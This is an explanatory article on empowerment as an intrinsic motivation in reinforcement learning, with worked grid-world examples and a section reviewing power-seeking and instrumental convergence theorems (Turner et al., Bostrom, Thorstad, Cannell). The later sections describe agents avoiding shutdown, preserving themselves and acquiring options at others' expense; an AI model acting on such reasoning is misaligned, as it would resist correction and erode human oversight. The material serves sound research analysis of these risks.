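With *n* = 1, empowerment measures local openness. The middle of the hall scores best, and the far corner scores the same as the pit, although the walker can leave the corner but not the pit. By *n* = 9, the walker can reach all 20 cells from anywhere in the hall, so every hall cell scores log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Each pit cell still scores 2 bits, so the only remaining difference is between the hall and the pit.

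Raising γ doesn't have this effect. With *n* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the walker still heads for the middle of the hall and stays there. With *n* = 9, it has no reason to prefer one hall cell to another, whatever γ is. Arguments that far-sighted planning leads agents to keep their options open are about γ, so a large *n* alone doesn't make them apply.

When *n* is large, a loss of reachable states also has to be permanent to lower empowerment. If a ladder led from the pit back to the hall, the walker could get from any cell to any other, and with *n* large enough the pit would have the same empowerment as the hall, however slow the climb.

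The pit also raises the hall's score, because falling in counts as four more destinations. At large *n*, bricking up the door would lower every hall cell from 4.32 bits to 4. At *n* = 4, the score even draws the walker towards the pit, because the central cell nearest the door scores 4.25 bits and the one farthest from it scores 4.00.

### Blindness and boredom

Anthony (2017), in the thesis *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, calls the failure at short horizons "blindness" and the failure at long ones "boredom". Both failures appear in experiments from 2008, reprinted in the thesis, that compare empowerment with closeness centrality. This graph theory measure is high for places with a short average distance to everywhere else.

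In an experiment in the world with the pushable box, empowerment was computed with horizons of three, five and seven steps. It was the same wherever the agent was too far away to reach the box, and rose together with centrality once the agent was close enough. This rise began farther from the box when the horizon was longer.

The other used an artificial network of 400,000 nodes, where an agent could move along the links. Each new node linked to three existing ones, usually well-connected ones, so a few hubs had very many links and most paths were short. With two steps, empowerment tracked centrality well among the most central nodes but hardly distinguished the outlying ones. With seven steps, an agent could reach almost the whole network from almost anywhere, so the scores were close to the maximum of log₂ 400,000, or 18.6 bits, and the central nodes no longer stood out.

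The 2008 paper suggests starting with the smallest *n* and raising it until differences appear, but Anthony points out that one horizon may not suit the whole world. In a large grid with dozens of boxes, for example, a short horizon would produce many small peaks of equal height, one near each box, and the agent could not tell which peak was closest to the centre of them all.

### Influence that fades

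In the hall, a longer horizon can only add reachable cells. In a noisy world, it can also erase what the agent did.

Suppose an agent sets a switch to 0 or 1 and then leaves it alone. At every step, the switch flips by accident with probability 0.05. After *k* steps, the chance that it differs from the agent's choice is

$$p_k = \tfrac12\left(1 - 0.9^k\right)$$

and the information that survives is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin with that bias.

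| Steps since the agent set the switch | Chance that it is wrong | Surviving influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

This decay doesn't appear under the usual *n*-step definition, because the agent can act at every step up to the end. An agent that can set the switch ten times can rely on its last setting, after which only one accidental flip can occur. Its ten-step empowerment is therefore 0.71 bits, the same as its one-step empowerment. Similarly, a gardener who can weed until the morning of an inspection has full control over the result, but the garden might look very different after a month without weeding.

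To measure lasting influence, a researcher would have to count only the first *k* actions and look at the state some time later:

$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_k)} I(A_1,\dots,A_k;\, S_n \mid s), \qquad k < n$$

For the switch, *k* = 1 and *n* = 10 give 0.09 bits. This version needs an extra assumption about what the agent does between step *k* and step *n*. It might do nothing, act at random or follow its usual habits, and each choice can give a different value. The ordinary definition needs no such assumption, but a high value at a large *n* shows only that the agent could still affect the outcome if it kept acting to do so.

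### Systems with a time scale of their own

*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) examines how influence fades in linear systems, where the effects of the agent's pushes and of random disturbances add up. How quickly such a system responds and settles depends on its time constant, τ. In the simplest stable case, the effect of a push shrinks to 37 per cent of its size every τ seconds. After ten seconds, about 3.6 per cent of the effect is left if τ is 3 seconds, and almost none if τ is 0.6 seconds.

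In a stable system, an agent's empowerment does not grow indefinitely with the time horizon, because the effects of early pushes die away and only recent ones still make a difference. Tiomkin and colleagues prove that capacity approaches a finite limit if the agent sees the state perfectly and has a fixed total amount of control effort. Capacity is also finite in systems where every disturbance grows over time, because the effects of early pushes and early noise both grow, and the two growth factors cancel out. If the agent's sensor is noisy and its errors accumulate, as they do in this model, capacity falls towards zero at very long horizons.

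The paper also simulates systems with time constants of 3, 1.3 and 0.6 seconds. The control signal acts only during the first part of each run, to show which stretch of control affects the outcome. Empowerment peaked at a particular duration, which was shorter for systems with shorter time constants. Tiomkin and colleagues conclude that a characteristic horizon can emerge from the dynamics alone. This would be useful because researchers have mostly chosen *n* by trial and error.

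But a horizon that suits the dynamics may not help an agent choose where to go. In a linear system, capacity depends on the dynamics, the noise and the available effort but not on the starting state, so all states have the same empowerment at any given horizon. A pendulum's empowerment varies with its position only because its dynamics are nonlinear.

The hall has no noise, so the agent's influence over future states doesn't fade with time. The closest thing the hall has to a characteristic horizon is the nine steps needed to get from the far corner to the far side of the pit. A building with many rooms would have at least two such horizons, one for crossing a room and one for crossing the building.

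### Adding up many horizons

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* proposes "discounted empowerment", which avoids choosing a single *n* by combining many:

$$E_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, E_{k+1}(s)$$

Here *H* is the longest horizon in the sum. With the paper's settings of λ = 0.95 and *H* = 32, the weight is 1 for one-step empowerment, 0.63 for ten-step empowerment, and 0.19 for the longest horizon.

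Every horizon of nine steps or more adds the same amount to all 16 hall cells, so these horizons don't affect comparisons within the hall, but each one widens the gap between the hall and the pit. With the same settings, the central cell nearest the door scores about 3.5 more than the far corner and about 35 more than a cell in the pit. The walker still distinguishes open floor from a corner, but treats the fall as a far greater loss. A smaller λ narrows both gaps, especially the one with the pit. At λ = 0.5, the gap is about 1.5 with the corner and 2.5 with the pit. These totals are not capacities, because each term in the sum assumes its own best way of acting.

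Empowerment was mapped at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps in a grid world with five actions and 32-step episodes. The 32-step map was almost flat because the agent could get nearly anywhere from nearly any starting point. Agents were then trained to seek empowerment before being given the real task, which was to reach a particular cell.

For two of the learning algorithms, REINFORCE and actor-critic, they fine-tuned each pre-trained agent separately on all 167 possible goals. With five random seeds, this took 835 runs per algorithm. REINFORCE makes actions more likely if the episodes containing them earned a high reward. Actor-critic also learns to predict how much reward will follow from each state.

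With REINFORCE, agents that had first learned to seek empowerment needed less data to reach their goals than agents that started from scratch. Among fixed horizons, an intermediate *n* helped most, and shorter or longer ones helped less. Discounted empowerment did well without any tuning of *n*. The researchers say that performance depended little on λ, but they show results only for λ = 0.95.

The advantage shrank with stronger algorithms such as actor-critic learning, and there was no clear gain with PPO, a more advanced related method that limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update. Agents using DQN, which learns a value for each action, improved somewhat in speed and final performance. The researchers suggest that empowerment steadies learning from noisy signals, which PPO already does by other means. The comparison also mixes two tasks, because the PPO and DQN agents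 saw images and had a new random goal in each episode.

A simpler explanation for the gain may be that the agent has learned to reach central locations. In the 2008 experiments, highly empowered places tended to be close to everything else, and an agent that already knows how to reach the middle of a grid is then only a short distance from most goals. This would also explain why an intermediate horizon worked best, since a very short horizon gives high empowerment to any open area and a very long one gives nearly equal empowerment to every location.

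Pre-training used as many steps as fine-tuning did for REINFORCE and actor-critic learning, and four-fifths as many for PPO and DQN, so it probably saves data overall only if the same pre-trained agent then learns several tasks. The researchers calculated empowerment from the known rules of the grid. They ran one test with noise, in which the agent slipped sideways a fifth of the time, but they used five-step empowerment instead of the discounted sum. It is still unknown how well the sum works when influence fades.

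### Looking past the plan

Discounted empowerment still gives full credit for reaching a dead end. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, tried to correct this with "soft-horizon empowerment". It separates the *n* actions that an agent is about to commit to from a further *m* steps, in which it could do anything. The agent chooses its plan as follows:

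1. For each plan of *n* actions, list every way of continuing for *m* more steps.
2. Average over these continuations to get a rough forecast of where the plan leads.
3. Group together plans whose forecasts overlap. Each group counts as one strategy, and the researcher decides how many groups there will be.
4. Compute the capacity over all *n* + *m* steps, and from each group take the plan whose continuations contribute most to it.

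In the hall, a plan that ends in the pit contributes little, because all its continuations end in the same four cells. The averaging in step 2 also resembles the measure of lasting influence above, with random behaviour following the plan. However, Anthony and colleagues use this averaging only to group plans, not to score them.

They tested the method in a puzzle based on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. A single box blocked a doorway. The player had no goal and had to select two of 256 possible four-step plans. When it looked three steps past the plan, about 95 per cent of the results fell into two sets of nearly equal size. In one, the player cleared the doorway by pushing the box to the left or right, and in the other it pushed the box into the doorway.

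When the player looked five steps past the plan, it usually left the box alone and stood next to it. From there it could still push the box either way, which gave it 38 possible outcomes (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the doorway. The longer horizon made the player put off a choice it had made at once with the shorter one.

A harder puzzle had three boxes, each trapped so that one wrong push could leave it permanently stuck. Of about 268 million possible 14-step plans, only 13 freed a box. The player selected four plans as alternatives, looking five steps beyond the end of each. Over 100 runs, its selections included the best possible rescue of the first, second and third boxes in 81, 43 and 69 per cent of cases respectively. The second box could not be moved all the way out within 14 steps.

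Another test shows that an agent with a short horizon can give up an option without gaining anything in return. The player began on top of a wall between two rooms and could drop into either one, but couldn't climb back. With two planned steps and two more after them, it dropped into a room in all 1,000 runs, although staying on the wall would have left it with as many options over the next two steps (3.17 bits). The method scored moving off the wall higher because plans that lead deeper into a room share fewer outcomes with other plans. With a long enough horizon, the wall would have scored higher, since both rooms are reachable from it.

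The largest set of results comes from a maze game modelled on Pac-Man, in which three ghosts chase the player. The game had no score to maximise. A caught player could still see the maze but could no longer act, so its empowerment was zero. Anthony and colleagues ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of *n* from 1 to 4 and *m* from 0 to 4.

With *m* = 0, planning further ahead did not help the player survive. The player counted a state in which it was trapped or dead the same as any other state it could reach, so it did not try to escape. It survived longer with *m* = 1, and generally longer still as *m* increased further.

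The player also developed an odd habit of stepping back and forth between two cells until a ghost was directly behind it, as long as no other ghosts were near. That ghost's moves were then completely predictable, which increased the player's control. The player could also let itself be caught whenever it chose, and this counted as one more option in the empowerment measure.

The failure at *m* = 0 is weak evidence against ordinary empowerment, because the greedy rule described earlier scores an action by the empowerment of the next state, which depends on what the agent can do after that action. The maze shows that an agent has to value the position a plan leaves it in. Soft-horizon empowerment does this for plans of several steps, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with *m*. The researchers also had to give the player a model of how the ghosts move.

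### Chaining skills and goals

An agent can look much further ahead if it plans in skills or goals instead of single steps. Methods such as Variational Intrinsic Control already measure influence at the end of one long skill. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) shows how a planner could link many such skills.

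For each goal, their method finds a policy that is as likely as possible to reach it without breaking a constraint, such as running out of water. It also records the probability that the policy will succeed or fail at each place and time. Each policy starts at the place and time where the previous one finished, so a planner can predict the result of a whole chain by multiplying these probabilities, without simulating every step in between. Ringstrom and Schrater propose empowerment as a way for such an agent to decide which goals are worth having.

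In one of their examples, a driver earns a dollar for each trip that picks up passengers at two hotels and takes them to the airport, and needs ten dollars to get into a club. Each trip involves three goals, so earning the money takes 30. A search that considers all three goals at every point has 3³⁰ sequences to examine, or about 206 trillion. If the planner can also treat a complete trip as a single action, it has to look only ten actions ahead with four choices each time, which leaves about a million sequences. Planning only with whole trips would take even less computation, but it could miss the solution in other problems.

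Reducing the computation needed for search does not stop influence from fading. In another example, an animal has to fetch a key and then deliver honey and flowers across a mountain range, while drinking often enough to stay alive. Each movement goes in the intended direction 95 per cent of the time, but the best chain of policies succeeds with a probability of only 0.3 because the risks of the individual stages add up.

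If an agent's skills can take it from any state to any other, chaining them will give every state the same empowerment, just as 32 single steps did in the grid world. A fixed set of skills still limits empowerment, though chaining raises the limit. For example, with three skills there are nine possible two-skill plans, so empowerment is at most 3.17 bits.

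## Why would a long horizon make an agent keep its options open?

There are two separate arguments that a far-sighted agent will keep its options open. In one, empowerment is the agent's objective, so it wants options for their own sake. In the other, the agent has a different goal, and options help it achieve that goal. Both arguments depend on the planning discount γ, but they lead to different predictions about an agent whose goal lies behind a one-way door.

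### The price of a one-way door

In the hall with the pit, at a measurement horizon of nine or more steps, every hall cell scores 4.32 bits and every pit cell 2.00. An agent that receives the empowerment of each state as a reward therefore loses 2.32 bits at every step after it enters the pit. Suppose the agent can collect a prize once, at the moment it goes through the door, and the designer has set the prize's value in bits. The agent should go in only if the prize is worth more than the discounted sum of the losses:

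$$2.32\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = 2.32\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Death is a larger loss. A dead agent's actions have no effect, so its empowerment is zero and it loses the full 4.32 bits at every later step.

| γ | Price of entering the pit (bits) | Price of certain death (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 4.32 |
| 0.9 | 20.9 | 38.9 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 428 |
| 0.999 | 2,320 | 4,318 |

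At γ = 0.99, the agent would refuse almost any one-off prize behind the door, though a large enough prize would still change its choice. A one-in-a-hundred risk of death is an expected loss of only 4.28 bits, so the agent would accept that risk for a prize worth 5 bits.

The argument also fails when the reward is steady. If the pit gave a reward of 3 bits at every later step, a higher γ would multiply the reward and the loss by the same factor, so the agent would enter the pit whatever its γ.

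The discounted loss from entering the pit also depends on the horizon over which empowerment is measured. With one-step empowerment, the middle of the hall scores only 0.74 bits more than the pit, so at γ = 0.99 the loss falls from 230 bits to about 73.

An agent may also have to give up options now to have any later. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) reports that Mohamed and Rezende's agent stayed away from threats such as predators or flowing lava, even if that meant shutting itself in a tiny corner of the room.

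### Options as a means to other goals

The second argument began informally. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers counteracted them. Online discussions from the same period explored a related idea that went by several names, including Richard Hollerith's "goal system zero". The idea was that agents with many different long-term goals would start by gaining control of resources, so perhaps that first stage could itself serve as a goal. Critics replied that an AI with such a goal would be unfriendly. Others noted that an agent that discounts the future would have less reason to start this way.

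Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Self-preservation is one such aim, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. This gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself, whereas an agent that cares only about the next moment has no such reason.

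### POWER and its theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They consider worlds with a finite number of states, in which the agent receives a reward that depends on its state and always follows the best possible policy. They define a state's POWER as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

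$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from some chosen distribution, and $V^*_R$ is the highest expected discounted total reward the agent could earn from state *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

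The main example is a small decision tree. An agent at a junction can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down, and it can never come back. Shutdown is a single permanent state. Each room has two states the agent can move between. In the right room it can stay in either state, but in the left room it can stay in only one and must leave the other immediately.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The right-hand room has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In the left-hand room, from the state where the agent can stay, POWER is

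$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac23 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

which falls to 7/12, or 0.58, as γ approaches 1. If the better state is the one the agent has to leave, it can be there only every other step.

One can also work out how often each first move is the best one under these random rewards.

| First move | POWER, γ near 1 | Best move, γ near 0 | Best move, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.67 | 33% of goals | 47% of goals |
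| Left | 0.58 | 33% | 29% |
| Shut down | 0.50 | 33% | 24% |

A short-sighted agent compares only the three states it could enter next, so each move is best for a third of the goals. A patient agent compares the places where it could settle, so entering the room with more of them is best for more goals. Shutting down is still the best move for almost a quarter of the goals.

The theorems cover more than uniformly random rewards. For any reward function, we can list every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every such list, at least as many reassignments favour the first as favour the second. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example for the tree. If shutdown is worth 3, the two left-hand states 2 each and the two right-hand states 1 each,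 the agent should shut down. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the right-hand states, the agent should go right.

Two of the main results hold for any γ but require a strict symmetry, in which one set of options contains a copy of the other. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The first result is that the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER under most distributions of rewards. The second applies when two actions, A and B, lead to regions the agent can't otherwise reach. If the agent's options after A contain a copy of its options after B, then A is optimal for most reward functions.

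The remaining theorem covers more worlds but assumes γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters. It compares sets of outcomes an agent could maintain forever, such as staying in one cell or going round a loop. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining outcomes worth considering, the agent ends up in the larger set under most reward functions.

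The hall meets these conditions, because one can swap the four pit cells with any four of the 16 hall cells. With independent random rewards, the best cell to stay in is in the hall for 80 per cent of goals and in the pit for the rest, so one in five of these patient agents enters the pit and stays there. An agent maximising nine-step empowerment never enters the pit without a large prize.

Turner and colleagues apply the γ = 1 result to shutdown. A "game over" state leads nowhere else, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions if the agent could settle in several other states. In Pac-Man, being caught would cut the player off from thousands of possible long-run outcomes.

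Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether this also holds for how often an action is optimal. They caution that their theorems concern optimal policies in fully visible worlds, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their world.

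Thorstad's main objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, and we can't learn how likely training was to produce any of the reassigned goals by counting how many would favour another action. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that designers try to choose good rewards. The theorems are therefore best read as a starting expectation for someone who knows little about an agent's goal.

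### How POWER differs from empowerment

Both measures are higher in the hall than in the pit, but additional options affect them differently. Suppose a two-way door connected the hall to an annexe with 80 more cells. The table gives empowerment at a horizon long enough to cross the whole building, and POWER for independent random rewards between 0 and 1 as γ nears 1.

| Where the agent is | Reachable cells | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
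|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 4 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Hall | 20 | 4.32 | 0.95 |
| Hall with annexe | 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

Each fivefold increase in cells adds 2.32 bits of empowerment. POWER rises by 0.15 with the first increase and only 0.04 with the second, because the best of 20 random cells is already nearly as good as a cell can be. Having more cells to choose from would matter more if a few were worth vastly more than the rest.

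POWER also depends on the states an agent passes through, while *n*-step empowerment depends only on where it can be after *n* steps. Suppose a traveller spends today in one of two towns and tomorrow in one of two cities. On one map, each town has a road only to its own city, while on another, each town has roads to both cities. On both maps, the traveller has two possible locations today and two tomorrow, so empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But the second map allows four itineraries instead of two, so a traveller who likes one town and the other town's city can visit both. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of graphs to argue for POWER, though they accept that measuring influence over whole trajectories would fix this problem with empowerment. They also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of *n*, and show a state whose empowerment depends on whether *n* is odd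 or even, so it never converges as *n* grows.

Seeking POWER isn't always the best way to reach a goal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. Moving to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of goals, and the other move is optimal for two thirds. The higher-POWER state gives access to everything useful that the other does, and more, but going there is a detour for most goals.

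Both measures depend on which states count as different. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state in the decision tree with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, each of them a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if agents would enter, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see that the states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor guide to whether they would avoid shutdown.

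An agent that maximises empowerment can't take the second way out unless its designer changes the measure. A Dreamland of 1,000 connected states scores 9.97 bits, more than twice the hall's score, so the agent would enter it and lose all influence over the world outside.

### Do all goals converge on empowerment?

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, makes a stronger claim than the theorems do. In a realistic and complex world, Cannell argues, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals merge into a single "convergent golden path" as the planning horizon grows, and empowerment identifies that path. In the comments, Cannell writes this as a limit. With *V* for the agent's real values, *P* for a measure of power, $w_t$ for the state of the world at time *t* and *f* for a planner that finds the best course of action,

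$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

Cannell says that this holds for a "wide class" of values and cites convergence theorems, but Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish it. They show that some choices are best for most goals, and a large minority of goals could still require the opposite.

The hall provides a counterexample. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it spends in one pit cell. At γ = 0.99, going there is worth nearly 100 in total, while an agent that follows empowerment stays in the hall and earns nothing. The gap widens as the agent becomes more patient, reaching nearly 1,000 at γ = 0.999. If the rewarded cell is in the hall instead, nine-step empowerment keeps the agent out of the pit but gives it no reason to go to that cell, because every hall cell has the same score.

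The hall example leaves no room for growth, and Cannell's claim is more plausible in a world where early gains make later ones possible. Suppose an investor has £100 that grows by 10 per cent a year and cares only about what the money buys in 30 years' time. The best plan is to save until then and spend the full £1,745. Another investor, who values only the ability to buy things, would also save for 30 years but would then buy nothing, so their plans differ only on the last day.

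Without a deadline, even the first investor may never spend. If a purchase's value is proportional to its price and γ is above 0.91 a year, waiting another year is always better than buying now. An investor who reasons this way every year saves forever and never buys anything of value.

Charlie Steiner and Steven Byrnes objected to Cannell's proposal that AI should empower people, arguing that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that caring about the long term favours saving over spending, but replied that designers could lower the discount factor to allow more spending. Lowering it too far, he added, would undo the convergence.

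Cannell also concedes that empowerment is a proxy only for an agent's long-term values, beyond some cutoff. The short-term values have to come from elsewhere, such as a model learned from people, which is why the title includes "almost". Cannell's example of using up empowerment is an expensive meal eaten alone at home, whereas paying for an evening with friends mostly converts financial empowerment into social empowerment.

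The concession makes the proposal more sensible, but someone still has to choose the cutoff. One commenter pointed out that too early a cutoff makes the agent short-sighted, while too late a cutoff makes it hoard. The short-term part also matters less as γ rises. If an agent values every step equally apart from the discount, the first 100 steps make up 63 per cent of the total at γ = 0.99 but only 10 per cent at γ = 0.999. The short-term part, which would make the agent use what it has hoarded, is therefore weakest in the limit where Cannell expects convergence to be strongest.

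### Mixing reward with empowerment

A hybrid objective gives the agent something to spend its options on. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, add the two at every step:

$$\alpha \times \text{external reward} \;+\; \beta \times \log\frac{p(a \mid s', s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The logarithm compares how likely the action was given its outcome with how likely the agent was to choose it. Its average is the agent's one-step effective empowerment. A second version first trains a separate policy for empowerment alone, then rewards the agent for visiting states where that policy would have a lot of influence.

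Leibfried and colleagues prove that the combined objective of reward and empowerment gives each state a unique best value, and that repeated updating converges to it. In a small grid world, setting the reward weight α to zero gave high values to cells with many reachable neighbours and low values to corners and dead ends. Setting the empowerment weight β to zero gave the highest values to cells near the goal, and intermediate settings combined the two patterns.

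They then tested both versions on simulated robots, with ten training runs per method. The first version learned faster early on in Ant, a four-legged robot, and beat two standard algorithms in almost all tasks, but it did not consistently beat a third, Soft Actor-Critic. The second version added a reward to Soft Actor-Critic, which helped in Hopper and Humanoid but did not always help. The experiments measured performance on the original task, so they support the claim that empowerment helps early learning, but not the claim that it keeps useful options open.

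Garg and colleagues, who estimated an empowerment bonus from recordings, also added it to a reward for novelty. In several maze and robot-arm tasks, the combination worked better than the novelty reward alone.

Another approach treats the goal as a constraint. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, measure how many bits of influence the agent has left if it considers only ways of acting that are good enough for its task:

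$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, A_1,\dots,A_n)\big] \ge \bar Q_s$$

*Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given sequence of actions and then acts optimally, and $\bar Q_s$ is its minimum acceptable average. A parameter μ controls how strict the constraint is. The calculation is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, except that each correction also multiplies a sequence's probability by $e^{\mu Q}$.

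The first test was a nine-by-nine grid where each move went astray a fifth of the time and each step earned a reward of −1 until the agent reached its goal. With μ = 0, the agent averaged 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment, but choosing actions for empowerment alone reduced its expected reward by 1.78. As μ grew, both the empowerment and the loss of reward fell towards zero. Committing to a goal left the agent with almost no options, because in most cells only one course of action was good enough.

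In another grid, the shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel. At μ = 0.03, the agent walked to the entrance and stopped. At μ = 0.04, it stopped one step inside. It reached the goal only at larger values, and 0.17 was enough from every starting cell. At the lower settings, it neither went through the tunnel nor took the longer route, although it was penalized for each step it waited. A hybrid agent can therefore still keep its options open instead of reaching the goal if its designer sets the balance badly.

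Catenacci Volpi and Polani defend this caution for agents whose goals may change without warning. If the goal moved to a random cell, an agent in the hall could always reach it, while an agent in the pit would have only a one-in-five chance. This is a good reason to value options, but how much to value them depends on how likely the goal is to change, which empowerment alone doesn't measure.

### From keeping options to acquiring them

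An agent that maximises empowerment values gaining a bit exactly as much as avoiding the loss of one. Opening the annexe would add 2.32 bits, the same amount that entering the pit would remove. At γ = 0.99, an agent that would refuse a prize of 229 for entering the pit would also give up a prize of 229 to open the annexe. An objective intended to make an agent cautious about losing options therefore makes it equally keen to gain them, even when that means opening a door that belongs to someone else.

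In the second argument, the step from keeping options to acquiring them needs more support. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it. Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow, who also finds a bias towards preserving options but argues that disempowering people might remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad adds that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. For example, money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people still wouldn't rob a bank.

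*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power that is useful for all goals can rank every set of choices. In many situations, such a notion doesn't determine which option gives an agent more power, so knowing that power is useful doesn't predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that prediction becomes easier when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

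When several agents seek empowerment, one agent may gain options by reducing another's. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), two mechanically linked agents each maximised their own empowerment. They cooperated when they were about equally strong, but a dominance hierarchy formed when one was stronger.

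## How do agents that maximise empowerment behave?

An agent that maximises empowerment usually moves to a place from which it can quickly bring about many different outcomes, and then stays near it. Most experiments that show this are small simulations whose rules the agent already knows. Their horizons are generally one to ten steps, or up to about a second of simulated time. The Sokoban player described earlier, which looked up to 19 steps ahead, is an exception.

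### A maze and a pole

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues mapped the empowerment of every cell in a 100-cell maze. The walker moved as it did on the open grid, so each cell's empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of cells within reach.

| Horizon (steps) | Lowest score (bits) | Highest score (bits) | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
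| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells. Klyubin and colleagues expected this relationship to fail if a predator entered the maze, because central cells aren't necessarily safe. Empowerment would reflect the danger, since a dead agent can't affect anything. No agent moved through this maze, so the maps show only where an agent seeking empowerment would go if it could. An agent that moves only to cells with higher empowerment might stop at a local maximum on the way.

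In the 2008 study, an agent controlled a cart with a pole hinged on top, pushing the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Designers normally reward an agent for keeping the pole up, but Klyubin and colleagues gave this agent no task. For each state, they worked through all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and calculated how much information the pushes could give about the pole's final angle, which they sorted into 101 bins. The agent then followed the greedy rule described earlier.

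This was enough to keep the pole balanced. Beyond a critical angle, the pole falls whatever the agent does, and the score drops abruptly to zero. Among states where the pole starts at rest, the upright one scores highest. A state where the pole leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scores 0.07 bits higher, but the agent can't reach such a state by pushing, which is part of the reason it balances the pole.

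### Why a pendulum stands up

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, explain balancing by how sensitive a system is to small pushes. They start from the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing, and work out how far a small push at each moment would shift the outcome:

$$\delta x = F(s)\,\delta a + \text{noise}$$

Here $\delta a$ lists the pushes, $\delta x$ is the resulting shift in the outcome, and the matrix $F(s)$ gives the outcome's sensitivity to each push from state *s*. This is the Gaussian channel described earlier, so water-filling gives its capacity. The agent can convey more through pushes that shift the outcome more.

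A kick that sets a one-metre pendulum moving at 10 degrees per second has a different effect at the bottom of its swing than at the top. At the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back, and after half a second it is 3.2 degrees from where it started. At the top, gravity pulls it further away, and after the same time it is 7.3 degrees from upright. The same kick moves the pendulum more than twice as far from the top, so an agent has more influence over its future position there.

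Physicists measure this kind of growth with Lyapunov exponents, which give the rate at which two nearly identical starting points drift apart. Tiomkin and colleagues show that a version of these exponents limited to the directions an agent can push in is a special case of a generalised empowerment, in which a researcher chooses which actions count and when to observe the result. They tested three such choices on a pendulum, each with a horizon of half a second.

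| Version | Actions that count | What the agent observes | Time to reach upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary empowerment | All | Final state | About 13 s |
| Controlled Lyapunov exponent | First only | Final state | About 10 s |
| "Kicked" causal entropic forcing | First only | Whole path afterwards | About 10 s |

The motor could exert a torque of only 1 newton-metre, about a tenth of what it would take to hold the pendulum out horizontally, so the agent again had to build up energy by swinging. Once the pendulum was upright, tiny torques kept it there. The manoeuvre took ten seconds or more, but the agent could reach the top by following the greedy rule with a score that covered only the next half second, without planning the whole swing.

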